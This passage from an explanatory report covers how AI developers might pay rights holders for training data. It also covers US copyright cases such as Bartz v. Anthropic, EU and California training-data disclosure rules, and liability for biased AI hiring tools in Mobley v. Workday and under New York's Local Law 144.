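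The Japanese newspaper Nikkei reported that Sony's technology could attribute, for example, 30 per cent of a song to the Beatles and 10 per cent to Queen. The research produces scores for individual tracks, so calculating each artist's share would require deciding how to add up the scores and whether to count tiny scores on millions of tracks. If attribution decay also occurs in music models, many of those scores may be too small to measure reliably.

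When an AI company refuses to cooperate, Sony also wants to trace AI-generated songs by comparing them with existing music. In the research, methods without access to the model gave very different results from methods with access. A firm that promises "attribution-based" payment might therefore pay for estimated influence, for resemblance, or for the number of works it used. Several companies are developing systems to divide licence income from music, but Complete Music Update reports much debate about how to handle the data and the royalties.

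### Whether the money reaches authors

All these schemes pay whoever owns the rights, often a publisher, record label or film studio. *AI licensing fees may bypass creators, University of Amsterdam paper argues* (Rijo, 2026) describes a paper in which the law professor Elena Izyumenko argues that stronger copyright may therefore benefit these companies without raising the pay of the people who made the works. If Ana, Ben and Cleo had all transferred their rights to one label, the label would receive the $1,000, and what each of them got would depend on their contracts.

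Izyumenko disputes the claim that AI companies must pay for training because creators have a human right to payment. The European Parliament made a similar claim in March 2026, when it said that widespread copyright infringement by AI companies violates creators' fundamental rights. Izyumenko argues that the UN covenant on economic, social and cultural rights protects the interests of a work's author, who may no longer own the copyright, so paying a publisher does not automatically satisfy that right.

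She considers two alternatives: a levy on AI companies that would fund culture in general, and a legal right to payment that creators would keep after transferring their copyright. She finds weaknesses in both. A levy could work without attribution, but it might therefore pay people whose work the developer never used. A right that stays with creators would let payments bypass the label, but it would still need a rule for dividing the money among millions of creators.

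Collective licences could let authors' representatives take part in the negotiations. The UK's Copyright Licensing Agency is developing one for AI training with two societies, one for authors and one for publishers. According to Kochetkov, the licence would partly make up for the limits of opting out one work at a time. How much authors received would depend on how the two societies agreed to split the money.

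### The US court cases

How much developers have to pay in the United States depends largely on fair use, a defence that allows some copying without permission. Courts consider the purpose of the use, the nature of the work, how much of it the defendant copied and the effect on the work's market.

The largest payment so far comes from Bartz v. Anthropic, a case brought by three authors. In June 2025, Judge Alsup held that training on lawfully obtained books was fair use, but that acquiring and keeping pirated copies was not. Anthropic agreed to pay $1.5 billion, and a judge approved the settlement in July 2026. The settlement covers more than 482,000 books at about $3,000 each, and owners have claimed 91 per cent of those books, according to the Associated Press's *Judge approves a $1.5B Anthropic settlement over pirated books* (2026). About $101.5 million goes to the authors' lawyers, according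 to Law360's *Anthropic's $1.5B Copyright Deal With Authors Gets Final OK*.

The settlement didn't require anyone to measure a book's influence on the model. It pays about $3,000 for a novel whether the model memorised it or was barely affected by it, because the claim concerned how Anthropic obtained the books. Each book's copyright owners still have to divide the money. PayAuthors' *Bartz v. Anthropic settlement* (2026) reports that the parties expected the first payments by 15 November 2026, for books whose claimants agreed on the split or quickly resolved a disagreement about it.

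Under Alsup's ruling, a developer that buys one copy of each book may owe authors nothing more for training. Judge Chhabria's emphasis on market harm in Kadrey v. Meta could mean that developers need licences even for books they have bought. In Thomson Reuters v. Ross Intelligence, a case about a legal research tool, another court rejected the fair use defence. Kochetkov writes that the court found the use commercial and not transformative, and recognised a market for licensing training data. If courts count lost licence fees as harm, a developer's failure to pay for training becomes an argument against fair use.

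The New York Times's case against OpenAI, filed in December 2023, may matter more because it concerns both training and retrieval. By November 2026, the Times and other news publishers were asserting rights in 10.8 million works and waiting for a ruling on fair use (Rijo, 2026, *OpenAI quotes 20 briefs, US government included, against New York Times*). At the Bartz rate of $3,000 per work, damages would come to about $32 billion. The potential size of the damages explains why both sides are fighting so hard, although a court might value an article at much less than a pirated book.

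The US Justice Department filed a brief supporting OpenAI in September. On 30 October, OpenAI published excerpts from 20 briefs on its side, including the government's, but did not mention any filed for the publishers. It also left out the Wikimedia Foundation, which runs Wikipedia and had asked to file a brief supporting neither party. Wikimedia argues that training ChatGPT's models was probably fair use, but that fetching web pages and reproducing them in answers probably is not. If the court agreed, sites might be able to charge for retrieval but not for training.

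A single ruling is unlikely to end the litigation. Rights holders filed eight new AI copyright lawsuits in November 2026 alone, according to *Top Noteworthy Copyright Stories from November 2026* (Harfield, 2026), written for an organisation that represents rights holders.

Congress has not settled the question either. The bipartisan TRAIN Act would let copyright holders see training records to find out whether a developer used their work. Other bills would make developers liable for training on some or all copyrighted material. *How the next Congress will tackle AI copyright questions* (Giella, 2026) describes a White House framework from March that opposes any such legislation as interference with the courts. The administration believes that training is lawful, but suggests that Congress consider a voluntary system in which rights holders could negotiate together without breaking antitrust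 law. Bills that do not pass before the new Congress begins in January 2027 will lapse and have to be reintroduced.

### What developers have to disclose

A rights holder who doesn't know whether a developer used her work can't sue or ask for a licence fee with much confidence. The EU and California require developers to publish information about their training data, but neither requires them to say whether they used a particular work.

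| | EU AI Act | California's AB 2013 |
|---|---|---|
| Who must publish | Developers of general-purpose models | Developers of generative AI systems |
| Form | A template from the European Commission | A "high-level summary" in any format |
| Sources to name | Public and private datasets, crawled websites and the crawlers' names, user data, synthetic data | Sources of the datasets, their approximate size and any use of synthetic data |
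| Copyright | How the developer respects opt-outs | Whether the data includes protected works, and whether the developer bought or licensed it |
| Penalty | Up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | Up to $2,500 per violation |

The EU's template for public summaries of training content is six pages long. *Quality Assessment of Public Summary of Training Content for GPAI models* (Blankvoort, Pandit and Gahntz, 2026) explains that, under the law, the summary should be broadly complete rather than technically detailed, so that people can enforce their rights. Developers must publish a summary for models released since 2 August 2025 and have until 2 August 2027 to do so for older models.

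California's law originally required "a description" of the data. According to *The Limits of AI Data Transparency Policy* (Shen, Liu and colleagues, 2026), legislators changed this to "a high-level summary" and allowed general ranges in place of exact counts after developers and other critics objected that the requirement was vague and threatened trade secrets. Legislators also limited the law to generative AI. Developers must still disclose whether the data includes copyrighted works, but this is of little use to an author, because practically every large collection of web pages includes some.

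### What developers have published

The first disclosures under California's law were brief. OpenAI listed types of sources, such as publicly available data, data from partners, material from users and human trainers, and synthetic data. Google published one statement for all its generative AI products, from search to YouTube, and acknowledged that the data may include copyrighted material. Anthropic gave the most detail, but Shen and colleagues judge that none of the three disclosures was specific enough to protect copyright or personal data.

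In the EU, small developers were the first to publish summaries of their training data. In January 2026, Blankvoort and colleagues found no summaries from Anthropic, Google, OpenAI, Meta, Mistral or xAI. Of the five documents they did find, the one for Apertus was the best. Just after enforcement began in August, the AI Accountability Lab at Trinity College Dublin, where two of the three researchers work, had found 39 summaries. Its online tracker, *GPAI Training Transparency*, later listed 80, and the lab believes another 46 models should have one. The lab grades each summary from A+ to F for transparency (how clear and complete it is) and usefulness (how well people can find, understand and use it).

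| Developer and model | Transparency | Usefulness |
|---|---|---|
| Swiss AI Initiative, Apertus 1.5 | B+ | A+ |
| Google, Gemini 3 Pro | C+ | C |
| OpenAI, GPT-6 Astra | C+ | D+ |
| Anthropic, Claude Mythos 5.1 / Fable 5.1 | C | D+ |
| Meta, Muse Spark | C | D+ |
| Midjourney, image and video models | D | D+ |

A low grade does not prove that a developer broke the law, because the lab chose how much each answer counts and also marks down summaries that leave out optional information. The lab reads the summaries but does not inspect the data, so it can give a high grade to a summary that is untrue.

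AI Accountability Lab's *Enforcement day is here! 39 public summaries assessed, 20 still missing* (2026) reports that no developer listed the specific websites it crawled, although the template for these summaries asks for them. Many said they used Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages, but not which version. Each version contains different pages, so a site owner who knew the version could look up her own site. Some developers, including Mistral, did not name their crawlers, so she cannot block those crawlers specifically in her robots.txt file.

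The painter from the fox example could not tell, even from a complete summary, whether a model was trained on her 300 pictures. She would need what Shen and colleagues call membership access, a way to submit a work and get a yes-or-no answer. They found no current policy that requires it. The TRAIN Act would come closer by opening the training records.

### How the rules are enforced

The European Commission has had the power to enforce the duty since 2 August 2026. It can evaluate models, restrict their access to the market and impose fines (Stan, 2026, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*). The 3 per cent limit on fines exceeds €15 million for any company with a turnover above €500 million.

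The Commission first used its new powers later that month. It asked more than 30 AI companies how they comply with EU copyright rules, including developers that had not published a summary or had ignored informal questions, according to Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité*. If a company doesn't answer, the Commission can send a further demand and then fine it. The AI Act gives authors no explicit right to sue over a poor summary, so they depend on the Commission to act.

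California's law names no agency to enforce it. Shen and colleagues expect the state's attorney general to rely on a general law against unfair competition. A private person could also sue, but would have to show that the missing disclosure, not the training itself, caused a financial loss, and could not collect the $2,500 penalty. Because of these limits, an author has more to gain from a copyright claim.

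### Why developers resist fuller disclosure

Developers' main argument is that their choice of data is a trade secret. xAI, which makes the Grok models, sued to block California's law, arguing that it forces the company to speak and gives competitors a "roadmap" to how it trains its models. The choice of data clearly has commercial value, but a list of crawled websites reveals much less than the proportions and filters a developer uses. Confirming whether one painting was in the training data reveals even less, although Shen and colleagues warn that a system answering many such questions could expose more. xAI has since published EU summaries for two Grok models, which suggests that a developer can disclose something without giving up its secrets. Those summaries received only C and C+ grades for transparency, however, so they don't show that a detailed summary would be harmless.

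Another objection is that the data is too large to describe. A list of billions of documents would be unreadable, but a search tool such as OLMoTrace does not have to show all of it. *How Big AI Developers are Skirting a Mandate for Training Data Transparency*, an article in Tech Policy Press, argues that if small developers can produce a summary, well-funded ones should be able to as well. That comparison is fair for the EU's six-page summary, but less fair for a search service that covers many models and several kinds of media.

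Developers also often do not know who owns the works they copied. This is a serious obstacle to paying the owners, but a weaker reason not to disclose the works, because owners can recognise their own in a searchable list. In the Bartz settlement, owners came forward for 91 per cent of the books. But books have titles, publishers and catalogue numbers, and the response would probably be much lower for forum posts or photographs that people have copied from site to site.

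Legal exposure may explain developers' silence better than the other reasons. A developer that names its sources gives rights holders evidence for a lawsuit. Shen and colleagues point out that a company may rationally prefer the small penalty for breaking California's disclosure law to the much larger risk of a copyright claim. The maximum penalty is $2,500 per disclosure violation, while the Bartz settlement came to $3,000 per book. Rights holders reply that the stated purpose of the EU's summary is to help people enforce their rights, so developers' fear of claims is no reason to weaken it. A final ruling that training is fair use would remove much of this risk for developers that obtained their data lawfully, but those that used pirated copies would still have a strong reason not to name their sources.

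## Who is responsible, and what firms do in practice

When a model's output harms someone, several companies may have had a chance to prevent it.

In one invented case, a retailer uses a screening product to rate 2,000 job applications. The product, which a software vendor built on another company's language model, gives lower ratings to people with gaps in their employment history, including a woman who took a year off for cancer treatment. In a second invented case, an advertising agency uses an image service to make a picture of a lighthouse for a client's packaging, and the result is a near-copy of a photograph.

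| | The low rating | The near-copy |
|---|---|---|
| Developer of the model | Can test it with paired résumés and retrain it, but doesn't see who gets hired | Can search its training images for a match and block the picture |
| Company in the middle (vendor or agency) | Can test the finished product and change its instructions | Can run an image search before delivery |
| Firm that uses the output (retailer or client) | Has the applicants' records, so it can compare groups or switch the product off | Can run the same search or withdraw the packaging |
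| Person harmed | Gets a rejection, usually without a reason | Can recognise the photograph if she happens to see the packaging |

The photographer can start a claim with her photograph and the packaging, but the applicant would need the ratings of many other people to show that the gap in her history mattered.

### Who pays for the lighthouse

In November 2026, the US Congress's research service updated its briefing on generative AI and copyright. Brinsa (2026), in *AI Copyright Is Three Problems and Your Contract Covers One*, concludes from it that whoever publishes an output bears the risk that it infringes copyright. In this case the publisher is the client, which never used the image service. Anthropic's settlement with book authors doesn't change this, because it covers only past acquisition and copying of books and leaves claims about outputs open.

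Some developers promise to cover part of the cost of copyright claims against their customers. In September 2023, Microsoft promised to defend business customers against copyright claims over the output of its Copilot products and to pay any resulting judgment, provided they had used the built-in filters and had not tried to produce infringing material. OpenAI made a similar promise two months later. Its terms excluded customers who knew or should have known that an output was likely to infringe, who had switched off safety features, or who had modified the output.

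An agency that typed the photographer's name into its request could fall under the first exclusion, and one that retouched the lighthouse could fall under the last. Yet a firm that wants to own the copyright in a picture has good reason to alter it, because US copyright requires a human author. The Copyright Office concluded in January 2025 that prompts alone do not give users enough control to make them authors. It had earlier registered *Rose Enigma*, an image that the artist Kris Kashtanova generated from a hand drawing, but only for the parts of the drawing that survived in the output. Under terms like OpenAI's, the edits that help a firm claim copyright could therefore remove its legal cover.

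A client that pays for exclusive rights to a picture made mostly by a model also gets less than it may expect. Brinsa points out that the exclusivity clause binds the agency, but not a competitor who copies the picture. He blames a division of labour inside firms, where lawyers read the vendor's terms, buyers read the agency's contract and designers choose the tool.

These promises cover intellectual-property claims but not a claim that a product discriminated against a job applicant, so responsibility for the low rating depends more on discrimination law.

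### Mobley v. Workday

The leading US case on that question concerns screening software in general, not only generative AI. Derek Mobley, a Black man over 40 who has anxiety and depression, applied for more than 100 jobs through Workday's recruitment software and got none of them. He sent one application at 12:55 a.m. and received a rejection within an hour. In 2023, he sued Workday rather than the employers.

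One of the disputed features, Candidate Skills Match, extracts skills from a job posting and a résumé and rates the match as "strong", "good", "fair" or "low". Another, Spotlight, measures how well an application fits a job, and Fetch suggests past applicants to recruiters. A vendor could build such features with a language model or with much older methods.

Workday argued that US discrimination law applies to employers and not to companies that sell them software. Judge Rita Lin of the US District Court for the Northern District of California rejected this argument in her July 2024 *Order Granting in Part and Denying in Part Motion to Dismiss*. Federal law defines an employer to include "any agent" of one, and Lin found that the plaintiff, Mobley, had plausibly alleged that employers handed Workday part of their traditional job of rejecting and advancing candidates. She gave the example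 of a vendor selling a tool that secretly rejected everyone from historically Black colleges. The employers could not be discriminating intentionally because they would not know, so nobody would be liable if the law did not reach the vendor.

The ruling matters to vendors of generative products because Lin looked at the task the employer had delegated, not at how the software performed it. At that stage, a judge assumes the alleged facts are true, so her ruling was not a finding that Workday had discriminated.

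The remaining claims rest on disparate impact, the rule that a hiring practice can be unlawful if it disproportionately excludes a protected group, even unintentionally. In May 2025, Lin provisionally let applicants aged 40 and over join a collective action, a joint case that people must opt into. The court's *Order Granting Preliminary Collective Certification* (2025) treats the system's effect on older applicants as a question they all share, even if employers weighted its ratings differently. More than 15,000 people have joined.

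Workday lost two more rulings in the summer of 2026. In June, Lin allowed claims under California law from applicants who live elsewhere, because Workday allegedly runs its tools from its California headquarters. Maatman, Brown and Underwood write in *California Federal Court Grants In Part And Denies In Part Workday's Motion* that under that law, Workday can be liable even if its customers are not. In July, Lin refused to let the company appeal a ruling on the age claims early, according to Law360's *Mobley v. Workday, Inc*.

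The applicants now also want class actions, which would automatically include everyone who fits a description. On 10 November, Workday opposed that request and asked Lin to break up the age collective. According to Bot Mutiny's *Workday Asks Judge to Block AI Hiring Class Action* (2026), Workday argues that there is no evidence that its AI features scored the overwhelming majority of the people who joined. It also says that each employer decides which features to switch on and whom to reject, so a court would have to examine the decisions job by job.

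Workday also says that applicants reported the same outcomes, rejection or silence, from 112 employers that had enabled a disputed feature and from nearly 500 that had not. If those figures are right, fewer than one in five of these employers used the features, which is a serious problem for so large a collective. The similar outcomes are weaker evidence, because most job applications fail and lists of rejections would look alike whether or not the software was biased. A useful analysis would compare the rejection rates of older and younger applicants, with and without the features.

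Nobody has produced that comparison. The applicants' expert did not analyse age because the data obtained so far does not include it. The employers hold the applications, and CDF Labor Law (2026) notes that customers own their data under Workday's standard contract. In May 2026, a magistrate judge therefore refused to make Workday hand that data over. Some employers had already told the applicants to ask Workday.

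Lin will hear both motions on 9 March 2027. If she breaks up the collective, its members could still sue separately, but few people would pay for experts and lawyers to contest a handful of job rejections.

The potential size of the case is also uncertain. Sellers (2026), in *Workday AI bias case moves forward, putting HR hiring tools on notice*, cites court filings stating that about 1.1 billion applications were rejected through Workday's software. That figure includes every rejection on the platform, whether or not an AI rating played a part.

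### What New York's audits measure

Since July 2023, New York City's Local Law 144 has required employers that use certain automated hiring tools to get an independent bias audit every year, publish a summary and notify candidates, even if no applicant has sued. The auditor calculates the share of each sex and each racial or ethnic group that the tool selects, then divides it by the share for the group with the highest share. The NYC Department of Consumer and Worker Protection's *Notice of Adoption of Final Rule* (2023) calls the result the impact ratio. If a tool selects 30 per cent of men and 24 per cent of women, the ratio for women is 0.8.

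The law requires employers to publish the ratio but sets no minimum. It also leaves out age and disability, so an audit that met every requirement would not have tested the claims in the age discrimination collective action against Workday.

Combining different jobs can hide a skew, as these invented figures show:

| | White applicants selected | Black applicants selected | Impact ratio for Black applicants |
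|---|---|---|---|
| Warehouse jobs | 60 of 100 (60%) | 150 of 300 (50%) | 0.83 |
| Office jobs | 90 of 300 (30%) | 20 of 100 (20%) | 0.67 |
| Combined | 150 of 400 (37.5%) | 170 of 400 (42.5%) | 1.00 |

The tool selects Black applicants less often for both kinds of job. The combined figures favour them only because more of them applied for the warehouse jobs, which were easier to get. Sellers cites Stanford research on the same danger, where tools pass an audit overall but still screen groups out.

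Employers also have considerable freedom to decide that the law does not apply to them. DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC's AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026) explains that the law covers a tool only if the employer relies on it alone, gives it more weight than any other criterion or uses it to overrule human judgment. A tool whose score counts for 40 per cent of a decision, alongside two criteria at 30 per cent each, is therefore covered, but it would not be if the score counted for 30 per cent and the other criteria for 35 per cent each.

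For *Null Compliance* (2024), student investigators checked 391 employers and found audit reports from 18 and the required notices from 13. Outsiders cannot tell whether the other employers broke the law, decided that it didn't cover their tools, or used no such tools.

In an audit published in December 2025, the state comptroller called the city's enforcement of Local Law 144 from July 2023 to June 2025 "ineffective". Seventy-five per cent of the auditors' test calls to the city's hotline never reached the department responsible. One caller was told to complain to the employer, according to Timko and Schmidt's *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements*. The department had reviewed 32 companies and found one problem, while the comptroller's staff found at least 17 potential problems at the same companies. All 32 had already published audits, so the review missed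 employers that had published nothing.

The department replied that it saw no evidence of widespread violations and lacked the resources to do more than respond to complaints. It accepted ten of the 13 recommendations in full and one in part. It declined to study why it receives so few complaints, to create a process for finding violations without relying on complaints, or to fully investigate the problems the comptroller had found. DLA Piper tells employers to prepare for stricter enforcement, but those refusals suggest the city is still unlikely to contact an employer that publishes nothing.

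### Rules that pull in different directions

A vendor that sells the same product across the United States and Europe has to satisfy several sets of rules.

| Rule | What it does |
|---|---|
| Illinois, since January 2026 | Bans uses of AI in employment decisions that have a discriminatory effect |
| Connecticut, since October 2026 | Stops employers from using an automated tool as a defence to a discrimination claim |
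| Colorado | Replaced its 2024 AI Act with a new law in May 2026 |
| EU AI Act | Classes software that filters job applications as high-risk; requires checks of its data for bias and human oversight |
| US federal purchasing, order of July 2025 | Tells agencies to buy only language models that are "truth-seeking" and ideologically neutral |

The state entries come from Mills (2026), *AI Hiring Bias Case Targets 15,000 Workday Claims*. Connecticut's anti-discrimination commission may take an employer's bias testing into account, but testing does not guarantee protection. Starting in October 2027, employers there must also tell people about the tools they use. Colorado's 2024 act would have required developers and deployers to take "reasonable care" to prevent discrimination. Mills attributes that standard to the state's AI Act without distinguishing the old version from the new one, so firms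 cannot assume from the article that the duty survived the change.

In the EU, the duties for high-risk systems were due to begin in August 2026. In November 2025, the European Commission proposed postponing them, to December 2027 at the latest for hiring software.

The federal government has moved away from the disparate-impact theory behind the Workday case. An April 2025 executive order directed agencies to give disparate-impact cases low priority. Bloomberg Government's *Workday AI Bias Suit to Go Forward as Age Claim Class Action* (2025) reports that the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission, which enforces federal laws against workplace discrimination, had backed Mobley earlier in the case, citing AI guidance that it later deleted. Neither step changed the statutes, so applicants can still bring disparate-impact claims themselves.

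The order on neutral models, *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government*, names diversity, equity and inclusion as an ideology that must not distort a model's answers. One of its examples is an image model that changed the race or sex of historical figures, much as Gemini did in 2024. In December 2025, another order argued that Colorado's original act might force models to give false results to avoid unequal effects on protected groups. The order also told the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws.

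State and federal demands conflict most when a state regulates a model's effects and a federal buyer objects to how the developer changes them. If a vendor finds that its model rates older applicants lower and retrains it until the gap closes, an Illinois employer would want that change, but a federal agency might ask whether the developer had built a political judgment into the model. In practice, the vendor can often keep separate versions for the two customers, because the federal order on purchasing concerns the answers of language models that agencies buy, not how private employers rank applicants. The vendor would then have to test and document both versions.

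Even without the federal orders, the Civil Rights Act of 1991 bans employers from adjusting employment test scores by race or sex, so a firm cannot add points to the scores of a disadvantaged group. A vendor has to remove the cause of a gap instead, which is much harder.

### What firms do

Larger firms commonly have a risk committee that approves new uses of AI and a list of tools that staff may use. In the lighthouse example, the list could exclude image services that offer no legal cover, but it would not stop a designer from naming a photographer in a request to an approved service. A vendor can also replace the model behind an approved product without changing the product's name.

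DLA Piper recommends that employers keep an inventory of their hiring tools, whether bought or built in-house, that records how much weight each tool's output carries. It also warns them not to assume that a vendor's audit meets the legal requirements. That is sensible when customers configure the product differently, since audit results for one set-up may not hold for another.

Vendors supply documentation and run their own tests. Workday publishes an "AI Fact Sheet" that mentions its bias testing. According to Claims Journal's *Workday Must Face California Lawsuit Over AI Bias in Job Screening Tools* (2026), the company told Reuters that it tests its products rigorously and that they look "only at job qualifications, not protected traits like race, age, or disability". But qualifications can reveal those traits. Mobley's résumé listed his 1995 graduation from Morehouse, a historically Black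 men's college, which strongly suggests his age, race and sex.

Firms also rely on human review, and Workday says its tools never make the hiring decision. How much protection human review gives depends on what the reviewer reads. If the invented retailer's product rates 200 of the 2,000 applications as strong, and a recruiter fills 50 jobs by reading only those 200, then a person has chosen everyone who was hired without anyone reading the other 1,800 applications.

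Surveys suggest that many employers let software go further than that. Sellers cites one by MyPerfectResume, a résumé-writing service, in which 73 per cent of employers used AI in hiring decisions and half said their tools automatically rejected "up to" 50 per cent of applications before any human review, which could mean very few. Reuters puts the share of US employers using such tools above 80 per cent, citing "numerous surveys". Neither article explains how the respondents were chosen, so the figures are only a rough guide to how common the tools are. They do not show how many employers check the tools for bias. Nor does the count of 18 published audits in New York, which leaves out any testing that employers did not disclose.

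### Why firms do not do more

Firms lack the technical means for part of the job. No training method produces a chosen level of bias, and no tool reliably identifies the works behind an ordinary output. Employers may also lack the data for a simple test, since many do not record applicants' age or disability. But technical limits do not explain why a firm skips the easier checks. An impact ratio needs only selection counts and simple arithmetic, and an agency can search for an existing photograph without knowing anything about the model.

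Unclear law is a better explanation for some delays. A firm that prepared for Colorado's first act had to start again when the state replaced it, and the central questions in the Workday case are still open after three years. Employers in New York have to judge whether the law covers a tool. But the ban on discriminatory hiring is decades old and applies whatever tool an employer uses. The comptroller also found potential problems, in matters as basic as whether the auditor was independent, at companies that accepted that the New York law covered them.

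Incentives are a bigger reason that firms don't do all they could. New York can fine an employer up to $500 for a first violation and up to $1,500 for each later one, and each day counts as a separate violation. A full year of unlawful use could cost about $546,500, but only if the city finds out. Applicants seldom know that software rated them, which Reuters gives as one reason there are few lawsuits.

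A firm that tests for bias and finds it also creates a document that an applicant's lawyer would want to read. In the Workday case, applicants asked for the company's bias-testing data, and in May 2026 Magistrate Judge Laurel Beeler ruled that attorney-client privilege protected it. Maatman, Brown and Underwood, in *California Federal Court Clarifies Limits On AI Bias Testing*, list the facts that persuaded her: Workday's lawyers had selected the data, the tests were for legal advice and not business use, and the company had not given the results to a regulator. They advise other firms to have lawyers direct their bias testing too.

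PYMNTS, summarising an article by other lawyers, says that Workday did have to produce the historical data behind its audits, which is hard to reconcile with Maatman and colleagues' description of the ruling.

The argument for this protection is that firms would test less without it. A company that had to give its opponents every bad result might choose not to test, but if the results stay confidential, its lawyers can read them and tell the engineers to fix the product. The applicants replied that Workday should not be able to advertise its testing and withhold the results. Beeler held that Workday did not give up the privilege by merely mentioning the tests outside the lawsuit.

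The applicants' objection failed in court, but it is strong as a matter of public trust. Customers who read the fact sheet learn that Workday tests for bias, but not what it found. According to *Mobley v. Workday, Inc* (US District Court for the Northern District of California, 2025), Workday had also told the court in 2025 that it had no data on the group membership of people in the material used to evaluate its models for bias. Both statements could be true if, for example, Workday inferred race from names in its tests, but outsiders cannot check.

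The conditions for privilege may also discourage the most useful kind of testing. When engineers run a bias test every week to improve a product, the test serves a business purpose, so its results are harder to keep confidential than those of a single test that lawyers commission. A firm that wants credit for its testing in Connecticut would have to show the results to the state's commission, and might then lose privilege in a lawsuit elsewhere.
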